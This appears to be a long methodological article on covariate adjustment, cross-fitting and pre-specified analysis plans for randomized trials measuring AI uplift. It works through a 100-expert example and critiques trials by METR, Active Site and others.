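Few uplift teams have scores from thousands of outsiders. A language model can make predictions without such scores, and it can read material that has no obvious place in a regression, such as a CV, a work sample or the description of a task. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can use these predictions to reduce variance without new estimators, by including them as covariates in a standard regression. It compares this to adjusting for a prognostic score, a single number that summarizes how well a person is likely to do without the treatment. If the prediction is useless, the regression estimates one unnecessary slope, which raises the variance by about 1% in a trial of 100.

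In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) measured the precision gain in three datasets. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is small and rather old, so current models might predict better.

Asking the model for each outcome directly did not work. It predicted that none of 1,003 defendants in one dataset would reoffend, and a prediction that is the same for everyone cannot explain any variance. The researchers instead showed the model two cases at a time, asked which was more likely to have the outcome, and counted how often each case was chosen. The model was slightly biased towards whichever case came first, so they presented every pair in both orders.

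The method worked best in an experiment that made some scientific papers free to read and measured their citations three years later. The original covariates were few and simple, such as the number of authors. The model compared the titles and abstracts of 1,248 papers from five journals in pairs. For each pair, it predicted which paper would get more citations and judged which was better on ten qualities, such as writing and the impact of the results. The table shows the gains over the original covariates as equivalent increases in sample size, calculated from the reported standard errors.

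| Journal | Papers | Citation score only | Ten quality scores only | All eleven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | 393 | 7% | 17% | 47% |
| *Journal of Neurophysiology* | 278 | 21% | 32% | 41% |
| *FASEB* | 165 | 8% | 19% | 30% |
| *Genetics* | 211 | 5% | 27% | 26% |
| *Journal of Applied Physiology* | 201 | −9% | −4% | 8% |

Adjusting for all eleven scores together made the estimate more precise in every journal, consistent with Lowe and colleagues' statement that every journal benefited from the model's predictions. In the *Journal of Applied Physiology*, however, adjusting for either set of scores alone made the estimate less precise. This is surprising, because the citation score correlated more strongly with actual citations there (0.51) than in any other journal. A likely reason is that only about 27 of its papers were in the treated arm. With such an uneven split, the variance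 depends mostly on the prediction errors for those few papers.

The other two datasets contained no text, only ordinary covariates that the researchers wrote out as sentences for the model. For the defendants, the model relied heavily on past arrests and convictions. Those did not predict new arrests in this group, so the score was useless and the standard errors hardly changed. For 19,053 students in a trial of an algebra curriculum, the model's score was a statistically significant predictor, but it reduced the standard error only from 0.0733 to 0.0722, equivalent to a 3% larger sample. The students had already taken a pre-test, and the sample was big enough for a conventional model to capture most of the information in the language model's score.

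Language models also bring a risk that a home-made model doesn't. The papers date from 2007, and gpt-4o-mini's training data may include their citation counts. If free access affected those counts, the model's prediction would depend on the treatment and could bias the estimate. Lowe and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The quality scores were more useful than the citation score in every journal, although leaked outcomes should help the citation score most. When they asked the model where to submit each of the *Science* papers, it never suggested *Science* unprompted, and it chose *Science* only 12% of the time from a list of four journals. Both checks are reassuring but indirect, since a model's predictions can reflect a fact about a paper even if the model can't name the journal.

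A new uplift trial can rule out this kind of leak by using a model whose training ended before the trial began. The model's inputs must also predate assignment, which allows a work sample from the application form but excludes a draft that an expert wrote during the task. The team should fix the model version and the prompt before anyone sees the outcomes. Comparing every pair of the 100 experts in both orders takes 9,900 queries, which would cost about 75 cents at the rate Lowe and colleagues paid for the *Science* abstracts, and somewhat more for long CVs.

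If experts work on different tasks, a language model could also rate the difficulty of each task from its description, much as developers in some trials forecast how long a task will take them. With only 100 experts, it would be wise to average several ratings into one score beforehand, because using eleven separate scores would mean estimating eleven slopes.

### What the gains are worth in experts

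If adjustment removes a share $r$ of the variance, an adjusted trial needs only $100(1-r)$ experts to match the precision of an unadjusted trial of 100, and an adjusted trial of 100 is as precise as an unadjusted trial of $100/(1-r)$. The table applies percentages from the studies above to the running example.

| Source of the gain | Variance removed | Standard error (points) | Experts needed to match 100 unadjusted | Unadjusted experts needed to match 100 adjusted |
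|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health trials, binary outcomes (median) | 4.6% | 3.9 | 95 | 105 |
| Health trials, continuous outcomes (median) | 13.3% | 3.7 | 87 | 115 |
| Homework experiments, gain exceeded in 15 of 33 | 20% | 3.6 | 80 | 125 |
| Language model reading *Science* abstracts | 32% | 3.3 | 68 | 147 |
| Pre-test with a correlation of 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 | 64 | 156 |
| Facebook outcomes with MLRATE | 70% | 2.2 | 30 | 333 |

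The language-model figure is a best case, and it measures the gain over a few weak covariates. For a trial with a good pre-test, the algebra result is a better guide. A further 3% gain would make an adjusted trial of 100 experts as precise as an unadjusted trial of about 161, instead of 156.

Machine learning would also save little compared with the 36 experts saved by recording a pre-test. If it reduced the required sample by the 4% to 8% that List and colleagues typically found, a trial that needed 64 experts with a pre-test and ANCOVA would need 59 to 61. Even that saving assumes the model learns as well from a few dozen experts as it did from the larger samples in most of those experiments.

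## What happens when the model is chosen after the data are seen?

Forty covariates allow more than a trillion regressions, and each gives a slightly different estimate of the AI's effect. The harm from choosing one after seeing the data depends on what information the analyst used. A rule fixed in advance can select covariates inside each training set without invalidating the confidence interval. Picking the model that best predicts the scores, without knowing who had the AI, does very little harm. But an analyst who has seen the estimated effects can pick a model that makes a chance difference look like an effect of the AI, and cross-fitting doesn't prevent this.

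### A rule that runs inside each training set

Suppose the analysis plan lists all 40 covariates and uses a lasso to select among them separately in each training set. Nobody knows beforehand which covariates the lasso will keep, but each model is still selected without data from the experts whose scores it predicts, as cross-fitting requires.

Van Lancker and colleagues want trials to adopt this kind of plan, which names the full set of covariates and the selection algorithm instead of the final model. Practice may move in this direction, according to *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023). The drawback is that the team can't specify the fitted coefficients in advance. According to *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025), this doesn't change the false-positive rate in large trials, though regulators may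 prefer a model whose coefficients are already known.

The protection from cross-fitting covers only choices made inside the training sets. If an analyst runs a cross-fitted lasso, elastic net and random forest, and then chooses one by comparing them on all 100 experts, cross-fitting doesn't cover that choice.

### Picking a model without the arm labels

Suppose the analyst gets a file with the covariates and scores but no column for the arm, and looks for the model that best predicts the scores. If the AI changes nobody's score, the file contains no information about the arms, so a valid test of that hypothesis keeps its 5% false-positive rate after the search. The test needs no cross-fitting for the same reason.

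If the AI does work, the scores contain traces of the arms. Say it adds 6 points to everyone's score, none of the 40 covariates is useful, and the analyst picks the one most correlated with the scores. A covariate on which the AI arm happens to be higher has a slight advantage in this contest, because the AI arm also has higher scores. Adjusting for the winner then removes a little of the real effect. For a useless covariate, the expected loss is roughly

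$$\frac{\tau\,(z^2-1)}{n},$$

where $z$ is the covariate's correlation with the scores, measured in standard errors. The best of 40 useless covariates typically has a $z$ of about 2.5, so the loss is 6 × 5.25/100, or 0.3 points. That is small next to a standard error of about 4.

The analyst does have to include the arm when she fits the final regression, or the covariates can absorb much more of the effect.

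Shao and colleagues, for example, picked their "top three" covariates from correlations with the arms pooled. Keeping the analyst blind to the arms can be hard in an uplift trial, though, because she may recognise AI-written answers, and a large effect can split the scores into two visible humps. Someone else should prepare the file and include only the scores and baseline covariates.

### Picking after seeing the effects

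If an AI has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of producing at least one false positive. Ten adjusted analyses of one trial aren't independent, because they use the same scores and the same random assignment. If a pre-test explains 36% of the variance, the adjusted and unadjusted estimates have a correlation of $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$ across repeated trials. An analyst who runs both and reports whichever is significant has a false-positive rate of about 8%.

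The table gives the rate for ten analyses, assuming that the estimates are normally distributed and that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between estimates | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |

The reported effect also becomes too large. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates typically differ by about 2.4 points in the running example, so an analyst who always reports the higher one overstates the effect by about 1 point on average.

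In real trials, an analyst who has seen the data can often change whether a result is significant by choosing a different analysis. When Shao and colleagues used G-computation with all covariates on binary outcomes, 11% of the non-significant comparisons became significant, and 2% of the significant ones became non-significant. Some of the treatments worked and adjustment can increase power, so these percentages aren't false-positive rates.

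Cross-fitting doesn't prevent an analyst from looking at ten results and reporting only one. Each of the ten intervals may contain the true effect in 95% of trials, but if the AI has no effect, an interval chosen because it excludes zero always excludes the true effect.

A stricter threshold can make up for a known number of tests. If researchers run ten tests at the 0.5% level that Kelly and colleagues want for novel claims, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%, but a claim chosen from the ten results no longer meets their 0.5% standard.

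Shuffling the arm labels loses less power when the analyses are highly correlated. The analyst reruns all ten analyses on each shuffled dataset and records the smallest p-value. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is no larger than the one from the real data. This tests whether the AI changed anybody's score. The FDA accepts permutation tests with covariate adjustment. But the list has to include every analysis the analyst would have tried if the earlier ones had disappointed her, and nobody can reconstruct that list afterwards.

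### Picking the smallest variance

*Adaptive Pre-specification in Randomized Trials With and Without Pair-Matching* (Balzer, van der Laan and Petersen, 2015) proposes a way to use the data to choose the adjustment without letting the effect influence the choice.

1. The plan lists the candidate models, including one with no covariates.
2. The analyst splits the participants into folds and fits each candidate to all but one of them.
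3. For the people left out, she computes each candidate's contributions to the effect estimate, the $\psi_i$ of the AIPW formula.
4. After every fold has had its turn, she keeps the candidate whose contributions have the smallest variance.
5. She refits that candidate to everyone and estimates the effect by targeted maximum likelihood.

An optional second round selects a model for the probability of assignment in the same way.

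Selecting a model by variance is much safer than selecting it by p-value because the choice doesn't depend on whether the estimate is high or low. Two candidates with estimated effects of 2 and 10 points rank equally if their contributions have the same spread.

Choosing the model with the smallest estimated variance still tends to make the standard error too small, because the smallest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an underestimate. Suppose five candidate models are equally precise in a trial of 100 and their residuals have a correlation of 0.95. The selected model's standard error would be about 3% too small, which would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94.4%. With hundreds of very different candidates, the underestimate could be much larger.

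Balzer, van der Laan and Petersen developed the method for a trial of HIV testing and treatment in Kenya and Uganda, which randomized only 32 communities. In *Machine learning to optimize precision in the analysis of randomized trials* (2025), they report that the unadjusted variance was nearly five times the adjusted variance for new HIV infections. For viral suppression, adjustment made no difference. In eight later trials with two outcomes each, the ratio of unadjusted to adjusted variance ranged from 1.03 to 1.64. The median was 1.13, a reduction in variance of about 12%, close to what Shao and colleagues found in health trials.

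Balzer and colleagues emphasise that they never lost precision, but a loss could hardly have shown up. They report estimated variances, and the method is designed to choose the smallest one from a list that includes the unadjusted analysis.

Simulations are better evidence because the true variance is known. Balzer, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive selection of the optimal strategy to improve precision and power*, simulated trials of 500 people with five measured covariates. The candidates included stepwise regression, the lasso and a method that fits piecewise linear functions. When the covariates predicted the outcome, adaptive selection reduced the required sample size by 20% to 43%. Confidence interval coverage for continuous outcomes stayed between 94.2% and 95.0%.

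In *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure with 50 people and five covariates, three of which mattered. The candidates were a lasso and all 32 possible sets of covariates. The table shows how often each analysis detected a real effect.

| Analysis | Linear relationships | Curved relationships |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 36% | 41% |
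| ANCOVA, two of the useful covariates | 76% | 50% |
| ANCOVA, all three useful covariates | 88% | 53% |
| Adaptive choice of outcome model | 88% | 57% |
| Same, with adaptive choice of assignment model | 83% | 68% |

With linear relationships, the adaptive choice did as well as an analyst who knew the right covariates. The result is less clear with curved relationships, where the adaptive choice of outcome model detected more effects than the best ANCOVA, but its estimates had about 9% more variance. Its confidence intervals must therefore have been narrower relative to the real error, which is consistent with its higher false-positive rate (5.4% against 3.4%). With 1,000 simulated trials, both rates are compatible with a valid 5% test. Zhou and colleagues' theory that the adaptive choice is at least as efficient as every candidate holds only in large samples.

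Modelling the assignment probability helped in the curved case because the assignment model included curved terms that the outcome models lacked. It reduced power in the linear case. An uplift team could more simply add a curved term for the pre-test to one of the outcome models instead.

Adjusting for five covariates in a trial of 50 people is far easier than adjusting for 40 in a trial of 100. For trials with few independent units or rare outcomes, Balzer and colleagues advise limiting the candidates to a few simple regressions, each with at most one covariate, and always including the unadjusted analysis. Balzer and colleagues noted in 2024 that random forests and similarly flexible models need further sample splitting. Smaller trials need more folds so that each model trains on nearly all participants.

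Researchers often ask why they need an adaptive method when they already know the best covariate. Balzer and colleagues answer that the best covariate is hard to predict and can vary between outcomes. I find this less convincing for a trial with a good pre-test, because in several of their own trials the method selected an earlier measurement of the outcome, which a sensible team would have chosen anyway.

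### Combining models

An analyst can also average the candidates. The Super Learner, a method for combining prediction models, selects either the best candidate or the weighted average with the smallest cross-validated error. The weighted average might give a weight of 0.7 to a regression on the pre-test and 0.3 to a lasso.

The weights depend on the scores, so with cross-fitting the analyst must compute them inside each training set. In the running example, she would set aside 20 experts and split the other 80 into, say, ten groups of eight. She would use those groups to find the weights, refit the candidates to all 80 and predict the scores of the 20 she set aside. Zhou and colleagues want the plan to specify the list of candidates, the measure of error and the method for forming the groups.

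With 80 people, the fitted weights are noisy. Selecting one model from a short list is easier to explain, and averaging the models equally leaves no weights to estimate. I would choose either over fitted weights in a trial of this size.

### Picking a favourable split

Cross-fitting adds another choice, the random seed that splits the data into folds, and the estimate changes with it. Suppose the standard error is 3.3 points and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across splits. An analyst who tries 20 seeds and keeps the highest estimate raises it by about 1.5 points on average. If she instead stops at the first seed that gives a significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 12%.

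Fixing the seed in advance removes this freedom only if everything else that affects the split is also fixed. The same seed produces different folds if someone re-sorts the file, so Zhou and colleagues want the plan to state the order of participants too. Balzer and colleagues also want it to state the software version.

Even with a fixed seed, a single split can give an unrepresentative estimate. Taking the median over 100 splits reduces the variation due to splitting from 0.8 points to about 0.1, so another set of seeds would give nearly the same estimate.

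### What regulators ask for

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to specify the detailed procedure for an adjusted analysis "before any unblinding of comparative data". Reviewers will prioritize the pre-specified primary analysis over later analyses that use other models or covariates. The wording does not rule out choosing the procedure after outcomes come in, as long as the arm labels are still hidden.

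The guidance neither forbids nor endorses selecting covariates from the data. It recommends that companies discuss with the agency any proposal to do so, as well as any plan to use many covariates relative to the sample size, because the statistical properties of adjustment are best understood when there are few. It gives no numerical limit, but a trial with 40 covariates and 100 people would surely warrant that discussion. The guidance does not cover machine-learning adjustment.

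The FDA presents this advice as consistent with E9, a 1998 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) that strongly advises specifying the main features of the analysis in advance. The European Medicines Agency's 2015 guideline on baseline covariates makes recommendations similar to the FDA's. In 2022 the agency also issued a qualification opinion on PROCOVA, a method that adjusts for one prognostic score built from historical data. Zhou and colleagues, three of whom work at the FDA but don't speak for it, still relied on the FDA's 2023 text and the European 2015 guideline in November 2026.

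None of these documents binds an uplift trial. Kelly and colleagues offer the closest equivalent, and they list undeclared analytical choices among the threats to a trial's conclusions. At their verification level, an independent party confirms that the team registered a complete, timestamped plan before collecting data and that the code reproduces the reported results. An uplift team has more to declare than a drug company because the AI model's version, the prompts and the settings can also change.

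### An analysis plan for the 100 experts

The plan below is for the running example, with 50 experts per arm and a pre-test among the 40 covariates.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | Average treatment effect on the score, from the cross-fitted AIPW estimator with an assignment probability of one half |
| Covariates | All 40, listed by name. The short list is the pre-test, years of experience, familiarity with AI tools and the expert's forecast of her completion time |
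| Preparation | Replace the top and bottom 2.5% of each numerical covariate with the nearest remaining value. Fill gaps with the average over both arms and add an indicator for missing values. Use no scores or arm labels |
| Candidate models | (a) Arm only; (b) arm and pre-test; (c) arm and short list; (d) arm and a lasso selection from all covariates, refitted without the penalty |
| Limits on the lasso | No penalty on the arm; a penalty high enough to keep at most eight covariates |
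| Choice of model | In each training set of 80, use ten-fold cross-validation and take the candidate with the smallest variance of contributions. In a tie, take the earlier letter |
| Folds | Five folds of 20, with ten experts from each arm |
| Seeds | 100 splits, with seeds 1 to 100. Sort experts by ID first and record the software versions |
| Combining splits | Median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between splits |
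| Standard error | From the spread of the contributions, with the correction for fixed arm sizes. Use a t distribution with 98 degrees of freedom |
| Unadjusted comparison | Difference in means with its own interval, in the same table as the main estimate |
| Fallback | Drop a candidate from any training set where it fails to fit. If more than five splits fail completely, use ANCOVA with the pre-test and HC1 standard errors. If that fails, use the difference in means |

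Each candidate model uses the same slope for a covariate in both arms, because the arms are equal in size. If the covariates are useless, the procedure can choose model (a), which gives exactly the difference in means. The list has no random forest, but if the team has one trained on people outside the trial, they can add its prediction to the short list as a fifth covariate.

The team can use the fallback only if there is a software error, not because an estimate is surprising or an interval is wide. The team should expect the adjusted and unadjusted estimates to differ by a couple of points, and a gap of more than 5 points is a reason to check the code. If only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, the adjusted estimate remains the main result.

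The uplift team can test the plan on the real scores before anyone sees the real arm assignments. Balzer and colleagues did this in the HIV trial by shuffling the arm labels many times, running the full analysis each time, and confirming that no more than 5% of the shuffles gave a significant effect. With 1,000 shuffles, a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4% is consistent with a true rate of 5%. The team could save time by using one split per shuffle.

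Balzer then ran the locked code on the real data during a video call in April 2018, so her colleagues learned the result and the selected covariates when she did. An uplift team can do the same for free, and nobody will have to wonder whether the team had already run the code on the real data.

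## How have trials of AI assistance used baseline covariates?

The best-known trial of AI coding tools adjusts its main estimate for one covariate, and the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory adjusts for none. Samples in this field are small enough for covariate adjustment to matter. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues held interviews about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Only three had more than 1,000.

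The interviewees raised many problems, such as models that change halfway through a study and control groups that use AI anyway, but they did not raise statistical estimation, so Paskov and colleagues left that category out of their framework. This is a little surprising, since a trial of 110 people has a standard error almost as large as the 4 points in the running example.

### A developer's forecast as a covariate

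*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source software projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken.

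The main analysis is an ANCOVA on logarithms:

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i+\delta\log F_i+e_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI, and $F_i$ is the forecast of the time without AI. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so the estimate of $\beta$, about 0.174, means that tasks took $e^{0.174}-1$, or 19%, longer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%.

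The forecast is a valid covariate because the developers made it before the coin flip. It doesn't have to be accurate. If every developer forecast half the true time, the logarithms would all shift by the same amount, which $\alpha$ would absorb. The developers were badly wrong about how AI would affect their work, but they could still tell a long task from a short one, which is enough for the regression. Their estimates from the end of the study would not be valid covariates, since by then they knew which tasks they had done with AI.

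METR first tried to balance the conditions in advance by randomizing within blocks of tasks. The developers' task lists were too short for this, so the team switched to coin flips after 25 tasks. The estimated slowdown is 20% when those 25 tasks are excluded.

### How much precision the forecast added

Becker and colleagues write that the forecast "substantially increases our statistical power" but do not say by how much. Their published figures are enough for a rough calculation.

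1. On the log scale, the interval runs from 0.020 to 0.329, which implies a standard error of 0.079.
2. With 136 and 110 tasks, a standard error of that size means that the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.62.
3. The forecasts averaged 116 minutes in the AI condition, with a standard deviation of 80, and 106 minutes in the other, with a standard deviation of 63. If their logarithms are roughly normal, those logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.59.
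4. If actual times rise in proportion to the forecasts ($\delta=1$), the forecast explains about 48% of the variance in log time. If they rise less steeply, with $\delta=0.7$, it explains about 31%.

Adjustment would then have cut the standard error by between 17% and 28%. An unadjusted trial would have needed about 360 to 470 tasks to reach the same precision. A single number that a developer can write down in a few seconds reduced the standard error as much as a good pre-test would.

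Adjusting for the forecast also corrects for a small chance imbalance. Tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly longer on average, although the median forecasts were almost the same in both conditions. Under the assumptions above, the imbalance is at most about 0.05 on the log scale, so the unadjusted slowdown would have been up to about 25%. Adjustment therefore did not create the slowdown, and probably made the estimate a little smaller. With $\delta=1$, an unadjusted interval would have included zero if centred on 19% and barely excluded it if centred on 25%.

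The other covariates in the data seem to add little. Becker and colleagues leave out separate intercepts for the 16 developers because these explain very little once the forecast is in the model. METR's public data also include how familiar the developer was with the type of task and how much outside documentation they expected to need (Reinhart 2025, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*). METR started recording familiarity only halfway through the study, so an analyst using it would have to deal with missing values for the earlier tasks. Using a common slope for both conditions loses almost no precision here, because the 55–45 split is close to equal.

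### From log time to time

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to the whole regression. He would be happy with the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition and a public file with the developer, the condition and the time. METR's public data contain those columns and more. He also doubts that this design can measure a speedup precisely. Freedman and Lin also recommend showing the plain averages first. Recht's objection is less convincing as a reason to report only those averages, because random assignment justifies the adjusted estimate of $\beta$ in a large sample even if the equation is wrong.

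Recht has more reason to distrust the model at the next step. METR wants the ratio of the average time with AI to the average time without it, but $e^\beta$ is a ratio of typical times (geometric means). The two ratios are equal only if the residuals have the same distribution in both conditions, which randomization doesn't guarantee. If AI makes times less predictable, the residuals might have a standard deviation of 0.6 with AI and 0.5 without. With normally distributed residuals, the ratio of averages would then be larger than $e^\beta$ by a factor of $e^{(0.36-0.25)/2}$, or 1.06, so a 19% slowdown in typical time would be a 26% slowdown in average time. METR also computed the plain ratio of average times, which doesn't require this assumption, and found a similar slowdown.

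Better adjustment can reduce only the uncertainty within one trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their true effects varied as much as effects do in collections of medical and economic trials. It gives a 95% range from 55% faster to 193% slower, and a probability of between 66% and 79% that the average effect is a slowdown. These figures depend heavily on the assumed variation between studies, which a single trial cannot measure. In the medical trials, the average standard deviation of effects between studies is about 0.22 on the log scale. Combining this with METR's standard error of 0.079 gives a total of 0.23, and halving that standard error would only lower the total to 0.22.

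### The follow-up that METR distrusts

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It covers more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for those 10 developers and the other 47.

| Study and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
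| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes the real speedup was larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

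Covariate adjustment cannot correct for the tasks that developers hold back. Suppose that 60 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks take 5% less time with AI and the other 40 take 50% less, and that she submits only the 60. Even with perfect adjustment, the trial's estimate would be 5%, while the average over all her work is 23%. The forecast makes the comparison among the submitted tasks more precise, but the other 40 have no forecast and no outcome. If developers recorded forecasts for the tasks they held back, METR could at least see how those tasks differ.

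*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, fitted METR's regression to all the public data from the second study and found a speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. But TFD reports choosing the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because higher cutoffs gave a larger gap, so the 12% illustrates how large the selection effect might be.

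When developers withhold tasks before randomization, they change which tasks the estimate applies to. Abandoning tasks after randomization is worse because it can bias the comparison itself. In the second study, some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomized to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. METR also found that developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

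### When almost nobody succeeds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet only. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three.

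The team compared the arms with a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which uses no covariates. The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if AI access made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the nine successes in the AI arm 76% of the time.

Adjusting for covariates could have improved precision only slightly. Suppose a quarter of the participants had a trait that the team could identify, and 20% of them succeeded, compared with 1.2% of everyone else. Even such an extraordinary predictor would explain only about 12% of the variance in success, because most people with the trait would still fail. The standard error of the difference would fall from 3.8 percentage points to 3.6. Nine successes were also too few to identify such a trait, let alone estimate 40 slopes.

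The trial was designed assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so much lower that a more detailed outcome was more useful than any covariate adjustment. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. In exploratory analyses, 21 of the steps were each completed by a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm. Hong and colleagues also used a model to estimate the probability that AI helped people get further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task.

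They also pooled all five tasks, including a preliminary pipetting task, in a model chosen after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The two versions with a term for each participant's skill did far better, with log scores of −309 and −311 against −363 and −365. The novices evidently differed a great deal in ability, and a pre-test could have measured those differences, which showed up across tasks.

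Participants did the pipetting task with the tools they had been randomly assigned, so it was not a true pre-test. The median time to pass was two days in the AI arm and three in the internet arm. Adjusting for pipetting performance could therefore remove part of the AI's effect from the estimate.

### Baseline surveys from the fifth session

The trial's design figure dates all the "baseline surveys" to session 5 of 39. The lottery took place before session 1, so by then participants had already spent four sessions with or without AI. The trial's tables of baseline characteristics include prior laboratory experience, attitudes to AI models, confidence in one's own ability and perfectionism.

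The delay is harmless for questions about age or degree, which four days with an AI model cannot change. Ratings of how useful AI models are could have changed, since half of the participants had just been using them for laboratory work and the other half had not. Confidence could also have changed. Someone who had just found pipetting harder than expected might even answer a question about past laboratory experience differently.

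Hong and colleagues ran 27 balance tests on the full sample, and the smallest p-value was 0.21. Such tests are pointless for covariates recorded before randomization, but they make sense for a survey taken afterwards, because a difference could mean that the treatment changed the answers. These results are reassuring, but they can't rule out small changes or changes that cancel out on average. The main test used none of the surveys, so such changes could not have affected its result.

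Hong and colleagues instead used the surveys to examine who benefits from AI. They did this only for cell culture, where 53 of 77 people in the AI arm and 42 of 76 in the internet arm succeeded. They found no sign that the effect of AI depended on prior biology experience, prior AI experience or nonverbal reasoning, but the trial could have detected only very large differences.

The same analysis shows which traits would have been useful for adjustment. Experience with biology and with AI hardly predicted success, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.05 per standard deviation. Nonverbal reasoning was a stronger predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.91. But only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study. Eight weeks with a chatbot could affect who stays to take the test, though it probably doesn't change anyone's score on abstract puzzles.

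An odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to roughly a tenth of the variance in cell-culture success. If the team had given the reasoning test before randomization and planned to adjust for it, the gain in precision would have been equivalent to adding about 17 participants. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Most of that was fixed, so extra participants would have cost less than the average, but a short reasoning test is still cheap by comparison.

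### People as their own controls

Two other trials reduced noise by having the same people work both with and without AI.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, studied novices on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The estimate is almost six standard errors from no effect, so the study could detect the difference without covariates.

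Its design needs more scrutiny than its precision. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions from task to task in a fixed pattern. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, each worked in one condition and typically did one task. Alternation balances each person's ability across the conditions, but it isn't random, and participants could predict which condition came next. The comparison is fair only if the order of the tasks was unrelated to their difficulty.

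The study also compared participants' written responses, for example in how much they deferred to the AI. For continuous measures, Zhang and colleagues fitted a mixed model with a term for each participant and a term for each question. Like covariates, these terms account for differences in participants' ability and question difficulty, but neither has to be measured. If a model failed to converge, they used a simpler regression with a separate intercept for each question. For yes-or-no measures, they had three fallbacks in order. Such a list is good practice if the team writes it before seeing the results.

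*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial with 101 physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six patient cases in a counterbalanced order, two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. This gave 606 responses on 100 cases. Plans scored higher for including more of the right actions and avoiding more of the wrong ones, and serious errors counted for more. Both arms with AI scored higher than the conventional arm, with p-values below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis used crossed random effects, which can separate differences between physicians from differences between cases in a design like this.

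A crossover can improve precision far more than covariate adjustment usually does. Suppose each of the 100 experts in the running example did two tasks, one with AI and one without, and that an expert's two scores had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would be 2 points, compared with 4 when each expert does one task in one arm. Having twice as many scores would alone reduce it to 2.8. The calculation assumes that working with AI on one task doesn't change how an expert does the next one unaided.

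When each participant does the same number of tasks in each condition, traits such as years of practice cancel out of the comparison, so adjusting for them adds almost nothing. Adjusting for task characteristics is still useful. In the physicians' trial, the relevant characteristic is case difficulty, which random assignment could spread unevenly between arms.

Wu and colleagues also compared physicians who used AI with those who didn't and found a larger gap (p below 0.001). Physicians chose whether to use it, so randomization doesn't protect this comparison from other differences between the two groups. For example, more careful physicians may consult more tools.

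### Methods, plans and the 2026 guidelines

Neither METR's main regression nor Active Site's main test used lasso, double selection or cross-fitting. METR had one strong covariate for 246 tasks, so overfitting was not a danger. Active Site had nine successes, too few for any of these methods to work.

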